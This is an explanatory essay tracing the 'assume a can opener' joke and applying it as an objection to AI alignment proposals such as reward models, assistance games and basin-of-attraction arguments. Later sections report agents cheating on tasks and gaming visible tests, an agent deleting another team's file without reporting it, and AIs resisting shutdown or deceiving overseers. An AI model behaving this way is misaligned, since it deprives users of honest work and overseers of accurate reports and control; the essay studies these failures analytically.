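# "Assume a can opener": the economists' joke as an objection to AI alignment proposals

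## The economists' joke and its use in writing on AI alignment

People use the catchphrase "assume a can opener" to mock economists and other theorists for basing a conclusion on an unjustified assumption. It comes from a joke about castaways who have a can of food and nothing to open it with. The joke also fits an objection to some proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. The can-opener objection is that a proposal assumes a solution to the hard part of the problem.

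### The joke

The economist Kenneth Boulding told the joke in his book *Economics as a Science* (1970), and the online encyclopedia article *Assume a can opener* reprints his version. A physicist, a chemist and an economist are on a desert island with a can of food and no tools. The physicist and the chemist each devise "an ingenious mechanism for getting the can open". The economist says, "Assume we have a can opener".

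Boulding did not describe the mechanisms for opening the can. Later tellers did, and most of the mechanisms are bad. Popik (2010), in *Assume you have a can opener*, reprints several early tellings. In one, from the *Financial Post* of Toronto in May 1977, the engineer estimates the tensile strength of the steel and proposes throwing the can at a cliff, while the chemist wants to scratch the lid, put seawater on the scratches and leave the can in the sun until it corrodes. In a version from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), the two scientists conclude that almost anything they try will lose them a lot of the beans.

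These methods are poor, but the castaways can try them. If a can thrown at a cliff only dents, they can try something else. The economist's line can't fail in that way because it gives nobody anything to do. It sounds like competent work because economists do begin their models with "assume", often with good reason. This assumption is absurd because it removes the whole difficulty of the problem. The castaways have food and time, and lack only a way into the can, which anyone with an opener could open in a minute.

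*When the whip comes down* (2022), a discussion on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, includes a version of the joke that makes this clearer. The engineer suggests cracking the can with a metal wire fixed to a base. The economist asks where they are supposed to find a metal wire in the desert, then proposes that they assume a can opener. He doesn't notice that his own plan also depends on a tool they don't have. The same discussion mentions a version with a priest, who wants to pray for God to send a can opener.

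In another variant, printed in *New Scientist* in December 1977, the economist picks up a can and says, "Let us assume this can is open." The magazine gave the can-opener line as an alternative ending. The two endings are easy to confuse, but they differ in logic. Someone who assumes a can opener has at least identified a tool that would do the job, and the others could ask whether they can make one. Assuming the can is open takes the result for granted without explaining how to reach it. An alignment proposal could go wrong in either way, by assuming a component that nobody can build or by assuming that the AI system is already safe.

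### Where the joke came from

Boulding called the joke "a story that has been going around", so people were telling it before his book appeared. The book is probably the first to print it.

Popik suggests that the joke may have started with British economists, but the evidence is thin. He quotes a passage in which an unnamed "leading British economist" tells the joke using "tin opener", the British term. Google Books dates the volume to 1970, but Popik warns that the date may be wrong. Without that date, his collection has no evidence that the joke was told in Britain before it appeared in print in America.

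The earliest firm date is 13 February 1973, when Lindley H. Clark Jr. used the punchline in his *Wall Street Journal* column. In September 1974 *New Scientist* repeated a version it credited to Denis Healey, then Britain's finance minister. In this version, the castaways have a can of corned beef. The chemist thinks of dissolving the can but finds nothing reactive enough, the engineer bashes it with stones, and the economist assumes a tin opener.

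Some people credit the joke to the American economist Paul Samuelson. Petit (2009) posted it in *Joke on Economists* a few days after Samuelson's death and wrote that it "was attributed to" him, without saying by whom. None of the early tellings that Popik collected mentions Samuelson. The only support for the attribution is that people repeat it, and it may have arisen because people tend to credit good lines to famous people.

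By 1976 the joke had reached New Zealand, where a student put it to more serious use. Ward (1976) opened *Economics*, an article in the Victoria University student newspaper *Salient*, with a physicist, a biologist and an economist. The physicist wants to soften the can by focusing the sun through his glasses, the biologist gives up on the can and goes to look for fruit, and the economist assumes an opener. Ward spends the rest of the article looking for "imaginary can openers" in the economics the university taught.

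Ward found several such assumptions. The theory of perfect competition assumes that no firm is large enough to affect its market, which excludes monopolies. It also assumes that people affect one another only through the market, which excludes pollution. His best example comes from welfare economics, the study of which economic arrangements are better for people overall. That work often relies on a social welfare function, a rule that turns the wishes of every individual into one measure of what is good for society. Ward wrote that Lionel Robbins and Kenneth Arrow had shown such a function to be impossible in a free-market system, and that most welfare economists noted the difficulty and then assumed the function anyway. This overstates Arrow's theorem, which shows only that no rule can meet a certain list of conditions all at once. Still, the complaint matches the joke, since the economists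 assumed the part they knew was hard.

Ward made a second charge, about motive. If an economist leaves the cost of pollution out of the accounts, a factory's profits look larger than they should, and Ward suspected that somebody wanted that cost left out. This charge needs its own evidence, because whether an assumption is convenient for someone doesn't determine whether it is true.

*Paper Money* (1981), by George Goodman, writing as "Adam Smith", made the phrase popular. Goodman aimed the story at economists who kept assuming that inflation would go away. President Ronald Reagan told the joke at Purdue University in April 1987. According to *Assume a can opener*, the phrase is now familiar enough that many writers on economics use it without explanation. However, one participant in the Lawyers, Guns & Money discussion had recently mentioned it to a tenured economics professor who had never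 heard it.

Writers have also turned the phrase on people who are not economists. In 2009 Cliff May used it against diplomats working for peace in the Middle East, who in his view assumed leaders who did not exist. In 2011 an Australian columnist applied it to politicians who were "assuming away" the problem of getting a global deal on greenhouse gases. *Assume a can opener* is also the title of a commentary by Clark, Isch and colleagues (2024) on the design of psychological experiments, which proposes that research teams with rival theories work together to find where each theory explains more.

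### AI alignment and its vocabulary

The economics paper *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes alignment as the challenge of steering AI systems to follow intended goals and avoid unintended harmful behaviour. It also gives a commercial reason to care about alignment. A system may look impressive in the laboratory, but a company has little reason to use it on a large scale if it cannot be made to do the intended task safely.

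Steering is difficult partly because developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust the system many times so that its outputs score better by some standard, often a reward model, which is a program trained to stand in for human judgement. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one, and developers train the reward model to predict those choices. They then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned the wrong criteria from the comparisons, the AI can score highly with outputs that people would reject on a closer look.

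Some researchers openly list a scoring rule among the things they still need. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) includes "something to align to" in its research plan, meaning a mathematically well-defined function that assigns goodness scores to a model's outputs, or perhaps to states of the world. The function may be slow and impractical. ARC also lists a tool for telling whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", but as an optional extra.

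An overseer is a person or AI system that judges whether another AI's work is good and safe. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Rohin Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. An employer may hire someone whose work looks good "only because you are bad at evaluating it", and Shah thinks such risks are more severe with AI than with people. They would be greatest with superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because a human overseer might be unable to tell sound work from a clever mistake or a deception.

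Much of the public argument about these problems takes place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a discussion forum that covers many subjects, with a large share of writing on AI. The Alignment Forum is a related site for alignment research. Some posts appear on both, including *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026), which compares alignment with earlier engineering efforts by the person-years they took and guesses that the field has done about 10 to 20 per cent of the work.

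### The joke in writing on alignment

Searches for "can opener" and "tin opener" in posts, comments and newsletters found no author who uses the joke against an alignment proposal, so there is no basis for calling it a common argument in the field. Still, some alignment proposals closely resemble earlier targets of the joke. Ward's welfare economists assumed a correct measure of what everyone wants, and some proposals need such a measure too. May's diplomats assumed trustworthy partners who would do the difficult part, and a developer who plans to have a trustworthy AI solve alignment makes roughly the same assumption.

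Critics also make related complaints without the joke. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence within four years, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, welcomed the money and attention but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, because he could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder.

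That is close to the can-opener objection but not the same. A plan can leave the hard part as hard as before and still admit that nobody has solved it. Such a plan resembles the engineer's plan to open the can with stones, which may well fail but does not assume an opener.

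## What the objection says and when it is fair

The can-opener objection depends on four premises. Call the doubtful assumption X.

- The proposal works only if X holds.
- Nobody has X yet.
- X contains most of the difficulty of the original problem.
- The proposal gives no way to get X.

X may be something people would have to build, such as a reward model that correctly measures what they want, or an AI system trustworthy enough to do alignment research. X may also be a claim about the world, for instance that AI systems will improve slowly enough for developers to fix each new fault as it appears. If X is a claim, "nobody has X" means that nobody has shown it to be true, and getting X means finding evidence for it or acting to make it true.

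A critic needs all four premises. If the proposal can work without X, the critic can say only that it works less well that way. If X already exists, the remaining question is whether it suits the proposal. If X is missing but much easier to get than a solution to the whole problem, the proposer has made progress by replacing a hard problem with an easier one, and the critic can only make the much weaker complaint that the work is unfinished. And if the proposal includes a method for getting X, the critic has to show that the method fails, which takes an argument about its details.

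Many disputes are about how much of the difficulty lies in getting X. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct attempt at alignment has a 10 per cent chance of success, while a rival plan needs X and has a 95 per cent chance once it has it. The rival plan's overall chance is the chance of getting X multiplied by 95 per cent. If the chance of getting X is 10 per cent, the plan's overall chance is 9.5 per cent, which is no better than the direct attempt. If the chance of getting X is 50 per cent, the overall chance is 47.5 per cent. The two approaches are equally likely to succeed when the chance of getting X is about 10.5 per cent. A proposer who reports only the 95 per cent has left out the chance of getting X, which determines whether the plan is better than the direct attempt.

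This calculation assumes that the plan always fails without X. If the plan still works 40 per cent of the time without X, then even a 10 per cent chance of getting X gives it a 45.5 per cent chance of success, and the objection is much weaker. A plan that is no better than the direct attempt may also be worth trying as a second attempt. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 per cent. But they are unlikely to be independent if X contains most of the original difficulty, because whatever makes the direct attempt fail will probably make the search for X fail too.

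The objection is that nobody has X, even though the step from X to a safe AI can be valid. This differs from a charge of circular reasoning, which is that an argument relies on its own conclusion.

### Unrealistic assumptions in theories and in plans

Economists have a well-known reply to complaints about their assumptions, which is Friedman's (1953) argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that people should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by the accuracy of its assumptions. His first example is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and nobody can tell from that number alone whether it is close enough to zero for the formula to work. The formula is very nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly wrong for a feather. It also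 fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there, because the ball reaches its top speed long before it lands.

Friedman took the formula to mean that in many circumstances the air makes no appreciable difference, not that there is a vacuum. The important job is to find out which circumstances those are. He defended economic theory in the same way, arguing that firms behave as if they calculated how to maximise their returns, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles, whatever they are actually thinking. He even held that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because a theory that explains a lot with a little must leave out nearly everything. He added in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions do not make a theory significant.

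This is a good defence of many theories, but it does little for a plan. A physicist who uses the formula doesn't have to create a vacuum, because the formula gives the right answer for a ball falling through ordinary air, but a castaway who plans to use a can opener needs to have one. Friedman wrote in the same essay that any policy conclusion rests on a prediction about the consequences of doing one thing rather than another. The prediction behind an alignment plan is that an AI system will do what people intend if developers follow the plan. If the plan requires X and nobody can supply it, that prediction is false, and the plan fails by Friedman's own standard.

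AIER makes a similar distinction when it retells the joke. It calls the joke unfair to the model of perfect competition, which is inaccurate but useful, and fair to economists whose policy advice would need all-knowing, selfless officials to carry it out. Nurmi makes the same point about political science in *The F-Twist and the Evaluation of Political Institutions*. Everything in a formal model of politics may be unrealistic, but anyone who uses the model to evaluate real institutions relies on it corresponding to them.

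Friedman's test also needs results, which may come too late. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that researchers could not yet experiment on the very powerful systems they worried about, and that a failure with such a system might leave no second try. Developers can test a plan on weaker systems, but then they need a reason to think the results will carry over. So they have to examine the plan's assumptions in advance, which Friedman thought was a misguided way to judge theories.

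Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, objected that Friedman had failed to separate three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too small an effect to matter. A domain assumption states where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the reasoning, often as a first step. Nurmi explains the difference with an economist who assumes there is no government. At first the economist means that government has no noticeable effect on what they are studying. If it turns out to have a large effect, the economist may say the theory covers only situations where government does very little.

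Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, quotes Musgrave's conclusion that a theory becomes less testable, and so less significant, as its domain assumptions become less realistic. Nurmi accepts Musgrave's criticism of Friedman except on heuristic assumptions, where he thinks Friedman's slogan may still hold.

Developers can defend a plan by arguing that a problem it ignores is negligible, provided that is true. For example, they might ignore occasional mistakes by the people who compare an AI's outputs, on the grounds that a few wrong answers barely change what the reward model learns. This amounts to saying that the plan doesn't need perfect comparisons, so the same defence can't justify an assumption that the plan does need.

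A domain assumption can defend a narrower plan, such as one meant only for systems too weak to deceive their overseers. Unlike the economist, a developer can make the assumption true by refusing to build anything stronger. Conjecture allows for this, saying that researchers can solve alignment for AI of any strength, find a real limit on how strong AI will get, or enforce such a limit. Assuming a limit because it makes a proof possible is "not an argument, just a wish", unless doing so is a first step towards one of these three.

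A heuristic assumption is defensible in research because it can help people think, but someone has to remove it before anyone relies on the plan in deployment.

Musgrave also conjectured that, under criticism, a negligibility assumption may turn into a domain assumption and then into a heuristic one without anyone noticing. The same could happen to a researcher's plan to have each AI system inspect its successor, which assumes that the inspecting system will report honestly. When critics question this assumption, the researcher replies that dishonest reports are too rare to matter. When the critics produce examples, the researcher limits the plan to weak systems. When the critics point out that the plan was for superintelligence, the researcher calls honesty a simplification for a first paper. Each answer might be reasonable, but by the end the researcher no longer has a plan for superintelligence.

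### Assuming a solution in technical work

Computer scientists often assume solutions that they don't have, in arguments called reductions. A reduction from problem Y to problem X is a way to solve Y using a solver for X. For example, a machine that can square numbers, add, subtract and divide by four can also multiply, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4. To multiply 7 by 5, it squares 12 and 2, subtracts 4 from 144 and divides the result by 4, which gives 35. This proves that anyone who gets such a machine can multiply, even if the person who wrote the proof doesn't have one.

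If a solver for X would make Y easy, X cannot be much easier than Y. This is awkward for someone who defends an alignment plan as a reduction, because the better the plan works once it has X, the more of the difficulty X must contain. In the invented example, a person who gives alignment a 10 per cent chance by all routes cannot also give X a 50 per cent chance, since the plan alone would then succeed 47.5 per cent of the time. One of the two estimates has to change, and sometimes it should be the one for alignment, because a reduction can show that a problem is easier than people thought.

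In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer makes the related suggestion that aligning superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require resolving all the problems of philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. He offers no proof, and the term is an informal analogy to completeness for a class of problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would give a solution to every other problem in the class.

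He draws two lessons from computer science. When researchers find that a problem is NP-complete, a category of very hard problems, they usually stop looking for an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input size. But they keep working on methods that solve the problem reasonably well in a reasonable time. Similarly, a critic who says a proposal works only if X holds should check whether a rough version of X would be enough, since one may be available even when a perfect X is out of reach.

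Eliezer Yudkowsky's "methodology of unbounded analysis" makes a different assumption, that computing power is unlimited. The article *Unbounded analysis* explains it through chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfect chess by searching every legal sequence of moves. No real computer could finish that search, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Shannon already understood what the program had to do. Edgar Allan Poe lacked that understanding when he wrote about a supposed chess-playing machine that caused a sensation in 1836. He correctly concluded that the machine hid a human player, but his argument was mistaken. He thought no mechanism could play chess, because one move does not follow from another in the way that the steps of a calculation do.

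According to the article, nobody knows how to write a program that would be a "nice AI" even on an impossibly large computer. Assuming such a computer therefore leaves the hard part in place, and setting aside the question of speed helps researchers see what else they don't understand. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, was useful in this way because it let researchers show exactly how such an agent would fail to be aligned.

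You can use the method to check whether X contains most of the difficulty by supposing that you have X and looking at what remains. X was probably the hard part if the rest is trivial, but the main difficulty was somewhere else if the rest is still baffling.

The article describes two ways this kind of work goes wrong, both of which resemble the joke. One is to simplify away the confusing part. For example, researchers studying how an AI system could design a successor that keeps its goals might assume that the system can simulate the successor exactly. But a system has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so it could approve only successors weaker than itself. The article's remedy is to turn this defect into a new requirement, that the system must be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions.

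The other mistake is to hide the confusing part behind a symbol. A researcher might write that an agent adds up the expected effects of its actions, plus a term for any effects that change or destroy its own hardware, and never explain how to calculate that term. A programmer could likewise build a chess program around the "ideal goodness" of each move, use random numbers as placeholders, and discover at the end that nobody can write the code to calculate it. In both cases, according to the article, one sign of trouble is that the paper was very easy to write.

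### Soares on plans that miss the hard part

In July 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a very similar objection to a large part of the field in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He focuses on a difficulty he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend to many new kinds of task, but that the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He compares this to humans, who evolved under pressure to reproduce and then invented birth control.

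One argument Soares criticizes is Vivek Hebbar's. In Soares's summary, each step of training teaches an AI system both how to achieve things and what to aim for, so developers who had a perfect measure of good outcomes could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this assumes all the gains in ability come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, much as people get a large share of their abilities from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes. He writes that assuming otherwise is "simply assuming this hard problem away".

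Soares makes similar complaints about other plans. One is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. He thinks that making a very capable system reliably truthful is as hard as pointing it at any other goal, so the plan amounts to wishing that "the tricky problems were solved". Another plan, which he attributes to Evan Hubinger, is to find a training method that produces capable and aligned AI systems, and then make it public. He thinks this adds two steps to "an assumed solution".

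These summaries are weak evidence about what the researchers believed, because Soares warns that most of the dialogues in the post are imaginary and that he has probably misunderstood some of the proposals. His count also groups proposals that assume the key problems away with proposals that hope to avoid them. He lists nine or more of these, against about three MIRI-supported approaches and one or two others that he thinks address the core difficulty. Eric Drexler's proposal, which is on the list, would divide AI into narrow services so that no single system becomes dangerous. Soares doubts that this would work, but it is an attempt to manage without X rather than to assume it.

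The charge also rests on a disagreement about facts. Hebbar's argument depends on a forecast that an AI system's abilities will come mainly from training. Someone who thinks this forecast is probably right has not assumed away the hard part, because on that view the sharp left turn is not a hard part of the problem. Soares accepts that a person might not believe in the sharp left turn, and says he would like to hear why. The objection can show that a plan depends on a forecast, but showing that the forecast is wrong takes separate evidence.

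Stuart Armstrong is an exception in the post, because he and his colleague Rebecca Gorman asked Soares to quote them directly. Armstrong wants an AI system to update its reward function, the rule that scores what it does, whenever its understanding of the world changes. He had begun with image classifiers. In the training pictures, a face's expression always matches a word written on the image, so a classifier could learn to rely on either one. It is then given unlabelled pictures in which the two disagree, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The classifier should recognise that two rules fit its training and ask a person which one is right.

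Armstrong responded to the complaint that this is a narrow example by saying that years of work had convinced him that the key insights would not come from high-level philosophy or mathematics, and that the field needed practical experiments. Gorman added that researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study now. Armstrong and Gorman were claiming to have a way to get X, since they had a method and had started to test it. Soares called the request for labels a "fine simple tool" but could not see how it would make a far more capable system pursue a chosen goal. By then the argument was about whether a particular method would scale up, so the charge of assuming a solution no longer fitted.

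### Assumptions that authors declare

The economist in the joke openly assumes a can opener, so admitting an assumption is not enough to answer the objection. Whether the objection is fair depends on what an author concludes from the assumption.

Conitzer assumes that alignment is technically feasible and calls this "a big assumption". Nobody has shown it to be true, it covers a large part of the problem, and his chapter offers no way to bring it about. But he uses it to ask whether people would be satisfied with the result, not to support a plan. He answers with an analogy in which ants have somehow aligned human beings with their interests. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters to kill. In another, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information, and they cannot explain the fungus that is destroying the ants' colonies. The assumption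 makes Conitzer's case harder to argue, because he grants the optimists a technical success and argues that problems would remain.

*What Success Might Look Like*, a post from the Substack newsletter *Working Through AI*, assumes more. It supposes that people have solved "various technical and political problems" and describes the world that might follow. Alice runs a company whose superintelligence she cannot understand, and an AI assistant called Bob explains its work to her at a level she can follow. An international institution led by humans sets the values that developers train into AI systems, which seek human feedback and like approval. The post presents this world as a target, not a technical solution or a prediction.

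The objection mostly does not apply to the post as a description of a target. Such a description can help people decide what they want before they know how to get it, and critics can ask whether such a world would be good or stable. But the author also calls the target realistic, and that claim depends on whether anyone can solve the problems the post sets aside.

The objection would fully apply if a company adopted the post as its safety plan. One character, Charlie, questions AI systems and gives them feedback. The author concedes that Charlie could not catch a superintelligence that meant to deceive him, and relies on other AI systems to catch it, but those systems would already have to be trustworthy.

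## Proposals that need a correct measure of what people want

Some alignment proposals have a system maximise a score, such as the one a reward model gives. If the score correctly measures what people want, the system will do what people want. This reasoning is sound, but developers still have to find such a score. *Our Research*, a statement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, describes current AI as maximising a stand-in for value, such as clicks or dollars, and says that no one knows how to turn "be good for humanity" into an optimisation problem.

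All four premises of the can-opener objection hold for a bare proposal to "train the AI to maximise the right score". The proposal fails without the right score, and nobody has that score. If training works as proposed, finding the score is most of the work, and the proposal includes no way to find it. Developers can reply that their existing reward models are roughly right, and that a rough measure may be enough.

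### Why a nearly correct score can fail

In an invented example, a grader scores 1,000 plans from 0 to 10 and gets 999 of them right. The remaining plan would be a disaster, but a fault in the grader gives it an 11. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the disastrous one, while someone who searches all the plans for the top score will always get it.

Searching more plans increases the danger, even if the grader's accuracy stays the same. A person who draws 10 plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the disaster, and a person who draws 500 has a 50 per cent chance.

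Other mistakes would do much less harm. If the grader gave the disastrous plan a 5, a search for the top score would pass over it. If it scored one good plan too low, the search would find another. So the proposal has to assume that the grader makes no serious mistake among the plans it scores highest. An overall accuracy of 99.9 per cent is weak evidence for that, especially if a more capable AI can consider plans that nobody used to test the grader.

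### Over-optimising a reward model

Reward models fail in a similar way, though more gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a language model improves, and then gets worse, as developers push it towards higher scores from a reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained network). The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used these choices to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

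They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

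Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the results. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the language model's original ones. The gain in gold score was about d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants estimated from the data. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

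Random error alone would not produce this fall. If a score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average. True quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers in that data are always better, the reward model may keep favouring length after extra length has stopped helping.

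Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and use them to build a new reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. This method can improve a rough measure, but every round depends on the new comparisons being right.

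In the experiment, the judgments were right by definition because the gold model set the standard. This was a fair idealisation, since the aim was to measure the gap between a reward model and the standard it imitates. But Gao and colleagues noted that it leaves out a second gap, between human judges' choices and what people intend. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A larger reward model trained on the same feedback would have learned the same mistake more accurately. Other AI systems could help people judge, but people would then need a reason to trust those systems.

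Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with the language model GPT-4 judging the quality of the answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiments as its closest forerunner and defines over-optimisation as the stage where raising the measured reward lowers the true reward.

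### Cheating by current AI agents

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues thought too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Current systems act as agents that carry out tasks over many steps, and some often cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

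The exact cheating rates are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the best and worst models is much larger than that uncertainty, so an agent can be capable without cheating often.

The tracker provides less evidence about reward models. It records what agents do, and an agent may cheat because its training rewarded cheating or because it ignored an instruction. Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than gaming a scorer. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. The scenario does not show whether a faulty reward model caused this behaviour.

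A low cheating rate also doesn't show that a developer has found a correct measure of what people want. Testers can count only the cheating they recognise, so they can test only cases in which they already know what honest work looks like. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests, and warns that the resulting rates are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

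*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a more direct example of agents satisfying a measure without properly doing the task it was meant to represent. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in this way in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work.

### Learning values from behaviour

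Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, favours a design called an assistance game, which has no fixed score. The AI's aim is to give a person what that person values, but it starts out uncertain what that is. It assigns probabilities to many possibilities and updates them as it watches what the person does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a babysitting robot that normally takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One week the park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door. A robot with a fixed instruction would still try to go, whereas one in an assistance game would take her behaviour as evidence that she does not want the children to go.

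Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an AI thinks a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI announces the plan and the user stops it whenever it is bad, the expected value is 8, so the AI does best by leaving the decision to the user.

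Asking has that advantage only if the AI is uncertain whether the plan is good and expects the user to choose well. An AI that was sure the plan was good would gain nothing by asking. If the user allowed or stopped the plan by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 2, and the AI would do better to act without asking.

Researchers at MIRI call their objection the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that expects to learn from people could resist being switched off, keep learning until nothing useful is left to learn, and then act on its conclusions. By then it would have no reason to defer to anyone. This would be fine if its conclusions were correct, but they depend on a rule for inferring values from behaviour, which the designers have to supply. If that rule is wrong, the AI can study people for years and still reach the wrong conclusions.

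Suppose a smoker wants to quit but is addicted, and would take 90 per cent of their chances to smoke whether or not they wanted to. Their smoking is therefore no evidence of what they want. But the AI's rule is that people who want to smoke take 90 per cent of their chances, while people who want to quit take only 10 per cent, so each cigarette multiplies its odds that the smoker wants to smoke by nine. If the AI starts with even odds, it reaches 729 to 1 after three cigarettes, and more observations only make it more confident in its mistake.

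A better design would also take into account the smoker saying they want to quit, but it would then need a rule for how much to trust what people say. The designers could make the AI uncertain about that rule too, but the same behaviour would still fit both a person who likes smoking and a person who wants to stop and can't. Deciding between those explanations requires something besides the behaviour.

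Astral Codex Ten objected that assistance games had "kicked the can up a meta-level", since somebody still had to write the rule correctly the first time. Russell replied that writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. He argued that, by the critics' standard, computer science had never made any progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but denied that anyone knew such a rule. The square-root comparison only partly supports Russell, because people already have a square-root algorithm and can prove that it works.

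Russell also argued that an AI would become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. If they ruled out the exact truth but left in something 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit. This follows because Russell measures the difference by how much benefit people lose. The grader in the earlier example is wrong about only 0.1 per cent of plans, yet a search for its top score ends in disaster. A small error in a rule guarantees a small loss only if it is small in Russell's sense. Yudkowsky expects any rule that people can now state to miss by far more.

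Developers who train a network by rewarding good results also cannot directly write "learn what people value and pursue it" into it. Russell answered that future systems might combine trained networks with parts that people can program. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a short forum post, describes learning people's values as the easy step and getting the AI to act on them as the hard one. Even an AI with quite different aims would have a reason to learn what people want, for example to deceive them.

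### Starting close enough

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, another forum post, offers the more hopeful view that an AI may not need the right values at the start if it keeps correcting them. The post calls the set of starting points from which this would succeed a basin of attraction.

An invented formula shows how such a basin could work. Let x be the distance between an AI's values and the right ones, and suppose each revision changes x to x²/10, because an AI with worse values makes worse corrections. An AI that starts at 9 moves to 8.1, then about 6.6, then 4.3, and approaches zero. An AI that starts at 11 moves to 12.1, then about 14.6, and keeps getting worse. The edge of the basin is at 10, so a small difference in starting point near 10 can change the outcome.

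The post sets three requirements. The AI must be willing to change its aims, even though its current aims will always count against the change. It must care about what people want. And its revisions must make progress overall without taking it out of the basin. The post predicts that meeting this last requirement will take a large and difficult research project. It concedes that an AI that cares about what people want is already approximately aligned. It also says that a language model trained only on a great deal of human writing would very likely come to want things for itself, which would almost certainly put it outside the basin.

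The reply therefore requires a new assumption, "close enough", which is weaker than assuming a perfect measure of human values. This makes a very hard problem easier if the basin is large, but leaves most of the difficulty if it is small. The post treats the basin's size as an open question.

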